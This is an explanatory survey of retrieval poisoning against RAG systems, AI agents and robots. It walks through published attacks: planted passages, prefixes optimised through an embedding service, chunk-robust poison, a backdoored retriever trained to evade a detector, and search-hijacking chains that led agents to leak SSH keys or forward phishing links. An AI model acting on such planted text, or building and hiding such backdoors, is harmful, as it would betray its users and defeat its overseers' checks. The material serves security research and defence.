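# Retrieval poisoning in AI agents and robots: attacks, provenance and auditing

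## What does an agent look up, and why does it act on it?

Retrieval poisoning is an attack on AI systems that search a collection of material before they answer or act. The attacker adds false or crafted material to the collection, or tampers with the search itself, so that the system finds material that serves the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to alter the model that does the reasoning, and the user's request can be ordinary.

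*Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools. At each step the model reads the task and its history so far, then either calls a tool or gives its final answer. A tool may be a web search, a payment service or a robot's navigation software. An embodied agent is one whose decisions move a physical or simulated body, such as a vehicle or a robot.

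A language model's training doesn't cover the rules of one particular building or the events of last Tuesday. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software supplies such information by searching a store for relevant passages and giving them to the model along with the request. A store is any collection the agent searches, and a passage is one retrievable item in it.

### One request, step by step

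Suppose someone at the front desk of an office building asks a delivery robot to take a parcel to a laboratory on the fourth floor. The robot's store holds a few hundred passages about the building, including a rule that robots must ride the freight lift.

Much of the work happens before anyone asks for anything. An embedding pipeline collects the building's documents, splits them into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. When the request arrives, an embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too, and the software compares that list with the stored ones. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) writes, for a query embedding q and a passage embedding p, as

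cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of both lists, so that only their direction counts. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval returns the k passages with the highest scores.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers (Yammine and colleagues use 768), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the parcel request has the embedding (3, 4), and an attacker has added a false notice to the store that the freight lift is out of order and robots should go round by the loading dock. A parcel is easy to steal there.

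| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False notice about the freight lift | (8, 15) | 0.988 |
| True rule about the freight lift | (5, 12) | 0.969 |
| Opening hours of the parcel room | (12, 5) | 0.862 |
| Canteen menu | (4, −3) | 0.000 |

With k = 2, the software returns the false notice and the true rule. The false notice displaces the genuine passage on opening hours, which would have ranked second in a clean store.

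The two passages now enter the model's context, the text it reads in one go, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model writes a plan, and the control software turns it into movement. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this process as a = LLM(q, E_K(q, D)), where a is the action the language model produces from the query q and E_K(q, D), the K best matches in the store D.

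*SayComply* (Ginting, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a real system close to this illustration. The researchers compiled a store of 62 manuals, instructions and files and ran a Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in an office. Their software embeds the request, fetches the two most similar site instructions, and then picks the closest match among the manuals those instructions refer to. GPT-4, a model from 2023, reads the result and writes a sequence of tasks, but only the first task goes to the robot. Once the robot reports back, GPT-4 plans again.

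Retrieval clearly earned its place. Across 70 requests in simulation, the plans complied with the store 91.4% of the time, against 32.9% when GPT-4 had only floor plans and a map of the surroundings. Ginting and colleagues also made compliance matter more than obedience. Their planner seeks the tasks that maximise

p(request completed) + β · p(store's rules obeyed), with β much larger than 1,

so that a user cannot talk the robot into breaking site rules. The same weighting puts whoever writes the rules above the user. Ginting and colleagues ran no attacks, and in their system a prompt to GPT-4 stands in for the calculation, but the consequence for an attacker is easy to see: a false rule in the store should carry more weight than a false request at the front desk.

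### Relevance without truth

The cosine formula does not account for a passage's truth or its provenance, the record of where the passage came from, who wrote or changed it, and how it entered the store. A false notice about the freight lift is as much about the lift as a true one, so it can score just as high.

Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, found that similarity is a poor guide to truth. They compared 12 retrieval models with the general language models they were derived from. Each model had to pick the true continuation of a factual opening from four sentences, three of which had a single detail altered, so guessing would score 25%. The general models typically picked the true sentence 60–70% of the time, compared with 25–35% for the retrieval models, which chose by cosine similarity.

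Wu and colleagues then gave the best of these retrievers, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a thousand sentences to choose from instead of four by adding sentences from other questions. Its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they interpreted as acute sensitivity to distractors. But the drop looks small, because a random pick from a thousand would be right only 0.1% of the time. The retriever was very good at discarding sentences on other subjects but close to guessing which of the remaining ones was true. An attacker who writes on the right subject therefore only has to get through that near-random choice.

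### Why the model goes along

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval has little value unless the retrieved material influences the answer. But that material arrives in the same stream of text as everything else. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) says an agent should heed the developer first, then the operator, then the user, and last the environment, which includes anything the agent reads. In practice, most agents treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy, a failure Chu names "principal trust inversion".

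Two studies from October 2026 give reason to doubt that a model can discount an unreliable source by itself. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested whether models recognise which source has the better track record, and whether swapping the track records changes the models' choices. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters recognised the better source in 99–100% of cases, but the swap shifted their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models with similar recognition shifted much more. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions along with a prediction from a source of stated reliability. Both models shifted towards the predicted answer even when the stated reliability was 0%, which should have led them to rule that answer out.

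An agent also builds on what it has read. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) divides the work into query, retrieval, intermediate reasoning, tool use and final output, where each stage's output becomes context for the next. A false passage that is retrieved becomes a premise in the agent's reasoning. Every later step can follow correctly from the one before, so a checker that compares neighbouring steps finds nothing wrong.

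### Four kinds of store

In the familiar case, an agent looks up documents such as encyclopedia pages, manuals, news or a company's files. Other agents look up records of past tasks. Chen and colleagues studied agents that store earlier requests paired with the solutions they gave, and the model uses the retrieved pairs as worked examples. A poisoned record of this kind can work by demonstrating the wrong action, without stating anything false about the world.

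Rules are passages that the agent has to obey, as in the delivery robot's building. They can come from speech as well as from a manual. Before the hardware trials, Ginting and colleagues walked the Spot robot round the office and told it things aloud. The software transcribed the speech and filed it under the room where the robot heard it. They left it to future work to build a planner that takes account of the speaker's authority.

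Only embodied agents have spatial and visual memories. ReMEmbR, a single-robot system that Yammine and colleagues built on, writes a caption for every three seconds of video and stores the caption's embedding with the robot's position and the time. Their version for warehouse fleets embeds the video itself and pools memories from many robots, and an agent can search these memories by content, place or time. *RAVEN* (2026) describes a similar memory on a Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, which uses it to navigate large indoor spaces. These systems can turn a retrieved memory into a coordinate for a robot to go to, and when robots share a memory, the whole fleet can retrieve one robot's bad observation.

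### Two neighbouring attacks

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, object that "poisoning" can refer to training data, a RAG store, a tool description or a memory, and that each needs its own treatment. Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, so the damage is in the model's weights and in every copy of them. A planted passage doesn't change the weights. It has no effect until a search returns it, and it is gone once someone deletes it, unless the agent has already copied it elsewhere. An attacker can also use training-data poisoning to carry out retrieval poisoning, by corrupting the embedding model's training so that searches favour certain passages.

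Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads as data. It overlaps with retrieval poisoning when the hidden instruction is in a store that the agent searches. But an instruction can also reach an agent in an email that the user asks it to summarise, with no search involved, and a poisoned passage can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gives the example of a ticket seller who falsely promises to refund most of the price. An agent looking for the cheapest flight buys from that seller because it is following its user's wishes. Similarly, the false notice about the freight lift would work without the part about the loading dock if the dock were the only other route.

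Schlichtkrull tested how often such material gets through with 60 scenarios, from fake charities to useless products, in which a search has returned a misleading document and the agent must decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, included 88.6% of the documents on average. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, including 61.7%. Including a document in a summary is much less serious than making a payment or moving a robot, so these figures show credulity more than harm. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on actual choices between sellers. Ordinary-looking reviews with no command in them steered agents 60.4% of the time, about as often as injected instructions did (66.0%).

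The distinction between a false fact and an instruction is not sharp. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, a classifier Meta built in 2025 to spot injections, on pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which asserted authority in one version. The classifier told the versions apart barely better than chance. In a rule base the distinction almost disappears, because a genuine rule is itself an instruction that the agent finds in its data.

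### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can publish one page and hope that somebody's pipeline collects it. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the standard example, a store filled from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. An attacker with write access to the store is stronger, because the material is certain to get in. An insider or a supplier who hosts the store may have this access.

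An attacker's knowledge of the embedding model is separate from the power to write to the store. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the attacked component's internals and compute how a change of wording moves a passage's embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe inputs and outputs. White-box attacks are plausible in practice because many systems use embedding models that anyone can download, as Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) note in *PoisonedRAG*. They tested both cases, always with an attacker who could add passages but could neither read the store nor query the language model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one document per question.

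The user's query comes last. Many attacks only require the attacker to guess what people will ask. AgentPoison also requires the query to contain a trigger, in this case a phrase that activates the planted records. Requests without the phrase are unaffected. By contrast, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only a document that the user shows to an assistant, and who relies on the assistant to store the false memory.

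| Work | What the attacker can plant | Embedding model | User's query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues | A few passages per target question | White-box or no access, tested separately | Known in advance, unchanged |
| Chen and colleagues | Under 0.1% of the store's records | White-box, though triggers carry over to other models | Must contain the trigger |
| *ToxicRAG* | One document per target question | No access | Known in advance, unchanged |
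| Pulipaka and colleagues | Nothing directly; one outside document | No access | Guessed by topic |

We can't infer much from a result for an attacker with the powers in one row of the table about an attacker with the powers in another. To attack the delivery robot, the AgentPoison attacker would have to add a record to the store and also get a chosen phrase into what the person at the front desk types.

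### Three places to measure success

An attack on an agent has to succeed at retrieval, then at the decision, then in the outcome. If it works only through the planted passage, the chances multiply:

P(outcome) = P(retrieved) × P(decision, given retrieval) × P(outcome, given decision)

Chen and colleagues reported 82% success at retrieval and 63% end to end, which implies that about three in four retrieved attacks succeeded end to end. This is a rough estimate because both numbers are averages over different agents.

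Success rates with similar names can measure different things. *MIND* (2026) has separate rates for retrieval, for influence on the agent once retrieval has succeeded, and for the finished task. The last rate counts any wrong final answer, so ordinary mistakes can raise it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), "attack success" means that the agent stored the malicious memory, and "retrieval success" means that a stored memory changed the agent's later behaviour. Among studies that use "retrieval success" to mean retrieval, some require one poisoned passage among the k retrieved, and others require all of them.

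Measuring storage, retrieval and use separately also has a drawback, because a model can show a high rate of acting on false memories that it would seldom have stored. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored planted memories in up to 99.8% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored them in only 15 of the 200 cases aimed at agents' actions. Fifteen cases were too few to study retrieval and use, so the researchers tested those stages separately from storage.

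Outcomes are hardest to measure because robots also fail when nobody attacks them. *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026) compared memory designs in simulation using the same Qwen3.5-4B controller. The robot reached its target in 58.3% of runs with the best design and 10.0% with ReMEmbR. In 20 of the best design's 25 failures, the robot declared success too early. A robot acting on a poisoned memory could fail in the same ways, so the share of hijacked decisions can overstate the share of hijacked journeys. For example, the delivery robot may choose the attacker's route through the loading dock but be stopped by a locked door.

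## How does a planted passage get retrieved?

A planted passage must meet two conditions to change an answer, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The passage must rank among the k passages that the software returns for the target question, and it must then lead the language model to the attacker's chosen answer. The researchers check the second condition by showing the model the planted passage on its own, because a passage that produces the false answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside others.

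A retriever returns the k passages that score highest for a query, so a planted passage can be retrieved with any score as long as fewer than k genuine passages score higher.

### A worked example

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and the query is at (1, 0). The store holds three genuine passages at 20, 25 and 30 degrees from the query, and an attacker adds one at 10 degrees.

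| Passage | Embedding | Similarity | In context at k = 1 | In context at k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted, 10° | (0.985, 0.174) | 0.985 | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine, 20° | (0.940, 0.342) | 0.940 | No | Yes |
| Genuine, 25° | (0.906, 0.423) | 0.906 | No | Yes |
| Genuine, 30° | (0.866, 0.500) | 0.866 | No | No |

If the retriever returns one passage (k = 1), the model receives only the planted one. If it returns three (k = 3), the model also receives two genuine passages that may contradict the planted one, which has taken the place of a third genuine passage.

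The planted passage was closer to the query than it needed to be. At k = 3 it only had to beat the third-best genuine passage, which scored 0.866, so any angle below 30 degrees would have been enough. At k = 1 it would have had to beat the best genuine passage, which scored 0.940. A planted passage at 22 degrees (0.927) would therefore rank second at k = 3 but not be retrieved at k = 1. An attacker who planted three passages at 10, 11 and 12 degrees would supply everything retrieved at k = 3.

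### One part to rank, one part to mislead

The two conditions can pull against each other. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a passage that only repeats the question doesn't answer it. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted passage P from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of text. I is a short piece of prose, about 30 words long, that supports the false answer. GPT-4 writes it and tries again if the text fails to produce that answer, which took fewer than three attempts on average. S is there to raise the similarity score. In the black-box attack, S is a copy of the target question. In the white-box attack, software starts from the question and changes its words to find

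S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

where f_Q and f_T are the models that embed questions and passages.

Most later work builds on this 2024 attack. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. They tested 100 factual questions from each of three collections on eight language models from 2023. The black-box attack produced the attacker's answer in 88–99% of cases. Access to the retriever's internals added little because copying the question already worked well. These rates may be slightly high, since any reply containing the attacker's answer counted as a success. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies to one set of questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

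They also tried the parts separately. These are the results for Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with Google's PaLM 2:

| What the attacker plants | Share of the top five that is planted | Attacker's answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone (S) | 100% | 3% |
| The false text alone (I) | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The first part isn't always necessary. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, the false text alone filled 99% of the top five places and succeeded every time.

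The success rate of about 90% depends on conditions that favor the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so nearly everything the model read was false. Success fell when Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more than five passages, which brought genuine ones back into the context. It also fell, to between 52% and 72%, against an agent that wrote its own search queries.

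*ToxicRAG* reran the attack with only one planted document per question, on four small models from 2024 and 2025. The attack's success rate dropped to 22–46%, although on two of the three collections every search returned at least one planted document. That retrieval figure means little because, in the Natural Questions test, the store held only 115–127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, and a document planted for any question counted as a hit. On average, 47% of the top five results were planted, roughly what a random draw from that store would give.

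### Optimising a passage through the embedding service

Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker copies the question because the attacker cannot see any embeddings. But many companies rent their embedding model from a service that an attacker can use too. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can send text to that service and get embeddings back. This attacker knows the target question and can add one item to the store, but cannot read the store or inspect any model.

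The attacker starts with a malicious text D_adv, such as an instruction to an agent, and puts a short prefix x in front of it. The prefix has to maximise

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ∥ D_adv))

where E is the embedding model, q is the query and ∥ joins the two texts. Chang and colleagues call x a "trigger fragment", but unlike AgentPoison's trigger it is part of the planted item, and the user never has to type it.

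The item gets in if f(x) beats the K-th best genuine score, which was 0.866 in the worked example at k = 3. The attacker can't see that score and so pushes f(x) as high as possible. Trying every combination of words would take far too long, so Chang and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method, an established technique for searching by repeated sampling. At first every token (a word or part of a word) is equally likely at each of ten positions. In each round the software draws thousands of random prefixes, scores them through the embedding service and keeps the best fifth. It then updates the probability of each token v at each position:

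new p(v) = (1 − α) · p(v) + α · p̂(v)

Here p̂(v) is the share of the kept prefixes that have v in that position, and α sets how fast the probabilities move.

The search uses at most 150,000 calls. That costs $0.21 per target query with the cheaper embedding services tested, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's.

Chang and colleagues prove that the search gets close to the best prefix if each token contributes to the score independently of the others. Real embedding models only approximate this independence. When the researchers scattered the ten tokens at random through the malicious text, six of the eight embedding models they tested still retrieved it 68–91% of the time. OpenAI's model, which is much more sensitive to word position, did so only 6% of the time. But an attacker can optimise the tokens for their scattered positions.

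The main test covered 11 standard search benchmarks, with 100 queries from each and one planted item per query. Without a prefix, the malicious text never reached the top five results. Adding five to ten tokens almost always got it there on seven of the benchmarks. On two harder ones, it usually took about 15 tokens to get the text into the top five more than 80% of the time.

The size of the store made no visible difference, even between 36,000 and 8.8 million documents. The attack succeeded more often when fewer genuine documents closely matched the query. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document scored 0.82 on average when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A store with a single rule about a building's freight lift is therefore an easier target than an encyclopedia with fifty articles on lifts.

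The paper's abstract describes near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, but the researchers ran the 11 benchmarks with only one embedding model and compared all eight models on only one benchmark, a set of financial questions. On that benchmark, seven models retrieved the planted item every time and OpenAI's did so 90% of the time.

The attacker also needs to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Prefixes optimised on the other seven models worked against OpenAI's in at most 30% of cases. Prefixes optimised on OpenAI's model carried over better, with an average success rate of 74% across all eight models.

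### From a planted email to stolen keys

Chang and colleagues then tested whole agents on a mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of real company emails. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask. The researchers planted one malicious email for each question, then put the question to agents running GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. They repeated each test five times.

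In the most serious test, the attacker used the email to try to make the agent run code that would send them the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers). A team of agents running GPT-4o ran the code in 80% of cases when the email contained both the optimised prefix and a copy of the question, and in 72% when it contained only the prefix. A single GPT-4o agent ran it in only 2–4% of cases. Chang and colleagues suggest the team fails because the agent that runs the code receives it from a trusted teammate, without seeing the email or the user's question. GPT-4o-mini, which was easier to attack as a single agent, ran the code in 36–42% of team cases with the same two kinds of email.

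The optimised prefix was not needed to get the email retrieved in the GPT-4o team test. An email with just a copy of the question instead also reached the top five every time. It led to stolen keys in 56% of cases, compared with 58% when the malicious text was put directly into the model's context. Any extra success with the prefix must therefore come from something about the wording other than its effect on retrieval.

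The prefix improved retrieval in another test, where the email tried to make a single agent forward a phishing link. An email with a copied question reached the top five 56% of the time, because agents often rewrite the user's question before they search. With the prefix, the email reached the top five every time, and GPT-4o's rate of sending the link rose from 38% to 66%.

Deliberately rewording the question gave little protection either. It lowered retrieval by less than 10 percentage points on most benchmarks, and the attacker could recover the loss by optimising for several wordings at once. Chang and colleagues did not test their attack on hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keywords, or on rerankers, which re-score the retrieved passages before the language model reads them.

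### When the pipeline cuts the passage in two

An embedding pipeline splits a document into passages, often called chunks, and the attacker usually doesn't know how large they will be or where the splits will fall.

Suppose the pipeline splits the false notice about the freight lift after its first sentence. The first chunk contains the claim that the lift is out of order, and it ranks well when someone asks for a delivery upstairs. The second directs robots to the loading dock but doesn't mention the lift, so it may rank too low to reach the model. Splitting can do even more damage to Zou and colleagues' design. If it separates S from I, the highest-ranked chunk is just a copy of the question, which produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time.

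Earlier studies mostly missed this problem because they used very short documents, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out. They trained an attack to survive the cutting. Their poison writer is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small 2025 language model, which they fine-tuned by rewarding it for good passages. For a passage p, the reward adds four scores:

R(p) = R_ret + R_gen + R_lex + R_ppl

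The first score measures how well the planted passage matches the target question, and the second measures whether a stand-in language model gives the attacker's answer after reading the passage. The third repeats both checks with reworded versions of the question. The last is higher for more fluent text.

To simulate chunking, the training software cuts each passage at a random point, scores both pieces and uses the better score:

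reward = max(R(first piece), R(second piece))

A passage with all its important content at the beginning or the end does badly when the cut falls there, so the writer learns to produce passages that leave at least one effective piece wherever they are cut.

Hu and colleagues tested Confundo on questions about Harry Potter, with chunks of 128 tokens, k = 3 and Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. It produced the attacker's answer 88% of the time, against 54% for the next best attack. Its passages were about 31 words long, compared with 115.

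The researchers then removed what they call pipeline optimization from the training. Retrieval fell only from 100% to 91%, but attack success fell to 59%, so most of the loss came after retrieval. We would expect this if many of the retrieved chunks no longer contained enough of the false claim.

The main test favoured the attacker because the target system used one of the three embedding models from the training. But retrieval was also nearly perfect with retrievers not used in training, including a keyword method and a hybrid search engine. A reranker lowered the success rate only to 78%. The success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across different language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025.

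### Keywords, embeddings and links

In a larger comparison, *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested chunks of 512 and 768 tokens and found that chunk size had no consistent effect. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' result, since a single planted paragraph usually fits inside a 512-token chunk.

Pereira and colleagues varied the other parts of the system too, for a total of 432 configurations. They compared three kinds of retriever:

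- BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words.
- A dense retriever compares embeddings, as in the worked example.
- A graph retriever follows links between related documents.

The researchers used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results on average. The table gives the estimates in percentage points. "Under 4" means the effect was too small to be among the five the researchers listed for that measure.

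| Change | Planted passage in the top k | Attacker's answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense retriever instead of keywords | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| Graph retriever instead of keywords | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| k = 5 instead of k = 2 | +9.2 | Under 4.4 |
| Two databases instead of one | Under 4 | −4.4 |
| Two poisoned databases instead of one | Under 4 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | Not applicable | +16.9 |

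Keyword search did worst, but the attack was well suited to fooling it. Each planted passage opened with a sentence containing the question and then repeated its key terms, and BM25 ranks such passages highly. A prefix optimised against an embedding model, like Chang and colleagues', could well reverse the order of the first two retrievers. The graph retriever's advantage may also depend on this attack, which did not try to link the planted passage to other documents. The graph retriever kept out far more planted passages on questions from MS MARCO than on those from HotpotQA, where nearly all of them were retrieved at higher values of k whichever retriever was used.

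Retrieving more passages let in more poison but had a smaller effect on the final answers. The worked example shows why a higher k can help or hinder the attacker. A planted passage at 22 degrees is retrieved only when k rises above 1, so a higher k helps the attacker. One at 10 degrees is already retrieved at k = 1, and raising k adds genuine passages that compete with it. Zou and colleagues saw this competition because their planted passages already filled the top places.

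The last two retrieval changes in the table have to be read together. The second database was a copy of the first. If the attacker poisoned only one copy, clean passages from the other competed with the planted ones and lowered the attack's success by 4.4 points. If the attacker poisoned both, the two estimates add up to a rise of 1.8 points over a single poisoned database. Redundancy therefore helps only if the same false material can't reach every copy.

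The choice of language model affected the final answer most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) gave the attacker's answer more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout (2025) and declined to answer less often. These results are averages over 100 matched pairs of questions and cover only one kind of attack, so they indicate which choices matter better than they indicate the risk in any particular system.

### When the retriever itself is malicious

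All the attacks described so far add something false to the store, but an attacker who supplies the retriever doesn't need to. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), a developer downloads a malicious embedding model and uses it to index genuine documents.

The retriever behaves normally until a question contains a trigger. It has already embedded every passage by the time a question arrives, so a trigger can change the ranking only by turning the query's embedding towards a different passage. In terms of the worked example, the attacker turns the query instead of placing a new passage at 10 degrees.

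The attacker trains the retriever on two objectives at once:

L = L_clean + λ · L_attack

The first term penalises poor results on ordinary questions and the second penalises failure to carry out the attack on triggered ones. λ sets the balance between them.

Agents make it harder to get a planted passage retrieved because they may search several times and change the query each time. But in the system that Xu and colleagues attacked, the software attaches the user's original question to every new query, so a trigger in that question reaches the retriever in every round.

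One version of the attack makes the retriever return a chosen document in every search round. Xu and colleagues chose an existing article about an Italian cathedral, which was unrelated to most of their test questions. They tested two retrievers on 1,000 questions from each of two collections. When the trigger was present, the article ranked in the top three in every round for at least 99.8% of questions. The answers' F1 score, which measures their word overlap with the correct answers, fell by 22–30 points, even though the agent searched for about one extra round. Without the trigger, the article appeared for fewer than 3% of questions, and F1 stayed within about 2.4 points of the original retriever's.

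A second version hides useful evidence by promoting irrelevant passages. The third keeps the agent searching. At its strongest setting, it increased search rounds by 78–88% and the time per question by 80–126%, and made the answers worse.

A trigger can work without anyone deliberately adding it to a question. One of the triggers was a common English word, and the version of the attack that hides evidence also damaged the answers to unaltered questions that happened to contain it. An attacker could therefore pick a word that people use when they ask about a particular subject.

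Inspecting the store would not uncover the backdoor, because there is no false passage to find. Retraining the retriever on clean examples didn't remove it either. After up to 30 further passes through the training data, answers to triggered questions still scored 23–30 points below answers to clean ones.

Tests of the retriever itself can reveal a backdoor, but Xu and colleagues found a way to make one harder to detect. They added a second, weaker backdoor and then trained it away, which left the first one working. This lowered the score of Spectral Signatures, an established detector, from 46.5 to 29.3 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 50 is perfect detection.

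## How does a poisoned passage change an agent's reasoning?

An agent that searches several times should be harder to mislead than a system that searches once, because it can ignore a weak or suspicious passage from the first search, go back to the user's question and search again. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against an agent that wrote its own search queries, which is consistent with this.

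But repeated search also gives the attacker a new target, because what the agent reads in one round affects what it looks for in the next. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this.

### Leading the search astray

The KidnapRAG attacker can publish documents where the agent's search engine may index them, but has no access to the model, its instructions or the retriever. Many agents display their search queries and some of their reasoning, so the attacker first asks the target question and notes what the agent searches for. The attacker then publishes documents with three different jobs:

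- A bait document matches one of the agent's queries. It claims that something is wrong with the question and recommends a new search on an invented topic.
- Link documents cover the invented topic. Each gives a reason to continue and recommends the next search.
- The final document contains the attacker's answer.

No genuine passage competes with the attacker's on a made-up topic, so the attacker can easily get the text after the bait retrieved. The attacker needs new bait for each question but can reuse that text.

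Choi and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. ReAct is a standard design in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, searches and reads the results. WebThinker is a newer design for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The test questions, 100 from each of three collections, all require facts from several documents. The researchers compared KidnapRAG with seven older attacks. To give every attack the same help with retrieval, they used five documents for each of the agent's queries and opened each document with the query itself. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen phrase appeared in the final output. The ranges cover the three collections.

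| Agent and model | Zou and colleagues' attack | Best of the seven older attacks | KidnapRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 2–10% | 35–61% | 39–66% |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0–8% | 16–21% | 62–78% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B (2025) | 2–5% | 4–18% | 46–57% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B (2025) | 2–9% | 7–10% | 23–53% |

The low figures for Zou and colleagues' attack are only weak evidence that repeated search resists poisoning, because the test put that attack at a disadvantage. Zou and colleagues designed their passages to make a plausible wrong answer look true, but Choi and colleagues used the same harmful phrase as the attacker's answer to every question. No passage can make an unrelated harmful phrase look like the answer to a question about orchids. Choi and colleagues also did not run the attacks on a system that searches only once, so we can't tell how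 much of the resistance came from searching again.

The older attack, by Zou and colleagues, reduced accuracy even when it failed by this measure. The ReAct agent running Qwen2.5 correctly answered 68% of the HotpotQA questions with a clean store, but only 44% with the attack's passages in the store.

KidnapRAG's lead depends on the model. On Qwen2.5, an older attack that presents the user's task as finished and then gives a new instruction came within 1 to 5 percentage points of KidnapRAG, a gap that could be due to chance. KidnapRAG's figures are also slightly inflated because Choi and colleagues tried several numbers of link documents and reported the best result for each model and collection. For QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, success rose from 19% with no link documents to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four.

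An attacker who couldn't see the agent's searches did worse in most cases, but still succeeded 23–38% of the time against the two WebThinker models.

### Obeying, copying and reasoning

The final KidnapRAG document is a direct command to output the attacker's phrase. An agent that complies is following an indirect prompt injection, and we can learn little about its reasoning from that last step. The more interesting change happens earlier, when the agent abandons the user's question.

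Choi and colleagues tested the detour separately by removing the final document. The attacker's phrase never appeared, but the ReAct agent with Qwen2.5 still answered only 24% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, down from 68%. WebThinker with QwQ-32B recovered much better, falling only from 71% to 61%.

Merging the bait, links and command into a single document cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5 and from 51% to 6% for QwQ-32B. The same material was much more effective when the agent reached it through a series of its own searches. Repeating the user's question after the retrieved text reduced the success rate from 51% to 18% for QwQ-32B but not for Llama 3.3, where it was 66% with the reminder and 64% without.

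Copying is another simple explanation for a successful attack. If a passage states the attacker's answer and the model repeats it, the model may have done no reasoning. A study can show that a passage misled the reasoning only if the agent reaches a conclusion that the passage doesn't state, or changes how it works on the problem. An attacker might cause this in three ways: by supplying a false fact as a premise, by splitting a falsehood between passages that mislead only in combination, or by changing the tone while keeping the facts accurate.

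### A false fact as a premise

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that consult a knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes and links between them. They used a working system with about 42 million nodes that described a large body of software, including which functions call which others. An agent writes an exact query to such a graph rather than searching it by similarity, and the database returns whatever matches.

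The query can therefore be correct, and the database can answer it correctly, while the conclusion is still wrong. If G is the original graph, G′ the corrupted one, T(G) what the query tool returns and A the agent's conclusion, the attack succeeds when

A(T(G′)) ≠ A(T(G))

and the agent's reasoning from T(G′) is consistent.

The main experiment concerned SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. A program can prevent this by cleaning the text first. The researchers added three functions to the graph: one that receives a request, one that cleans it and one that passes it to the database. The cleaning function did not exist in the real software. Before the change, an agent reported that it couldn't confirm the program cleaned its input. Afterwards, it followed the links between the functions and concluded that the program appeared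 to be protected.

This attacker needs write access to the graph, which is more than KidnapRAG requires. But in the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, agents connected through a shared database session that let any authenticated user make changes.

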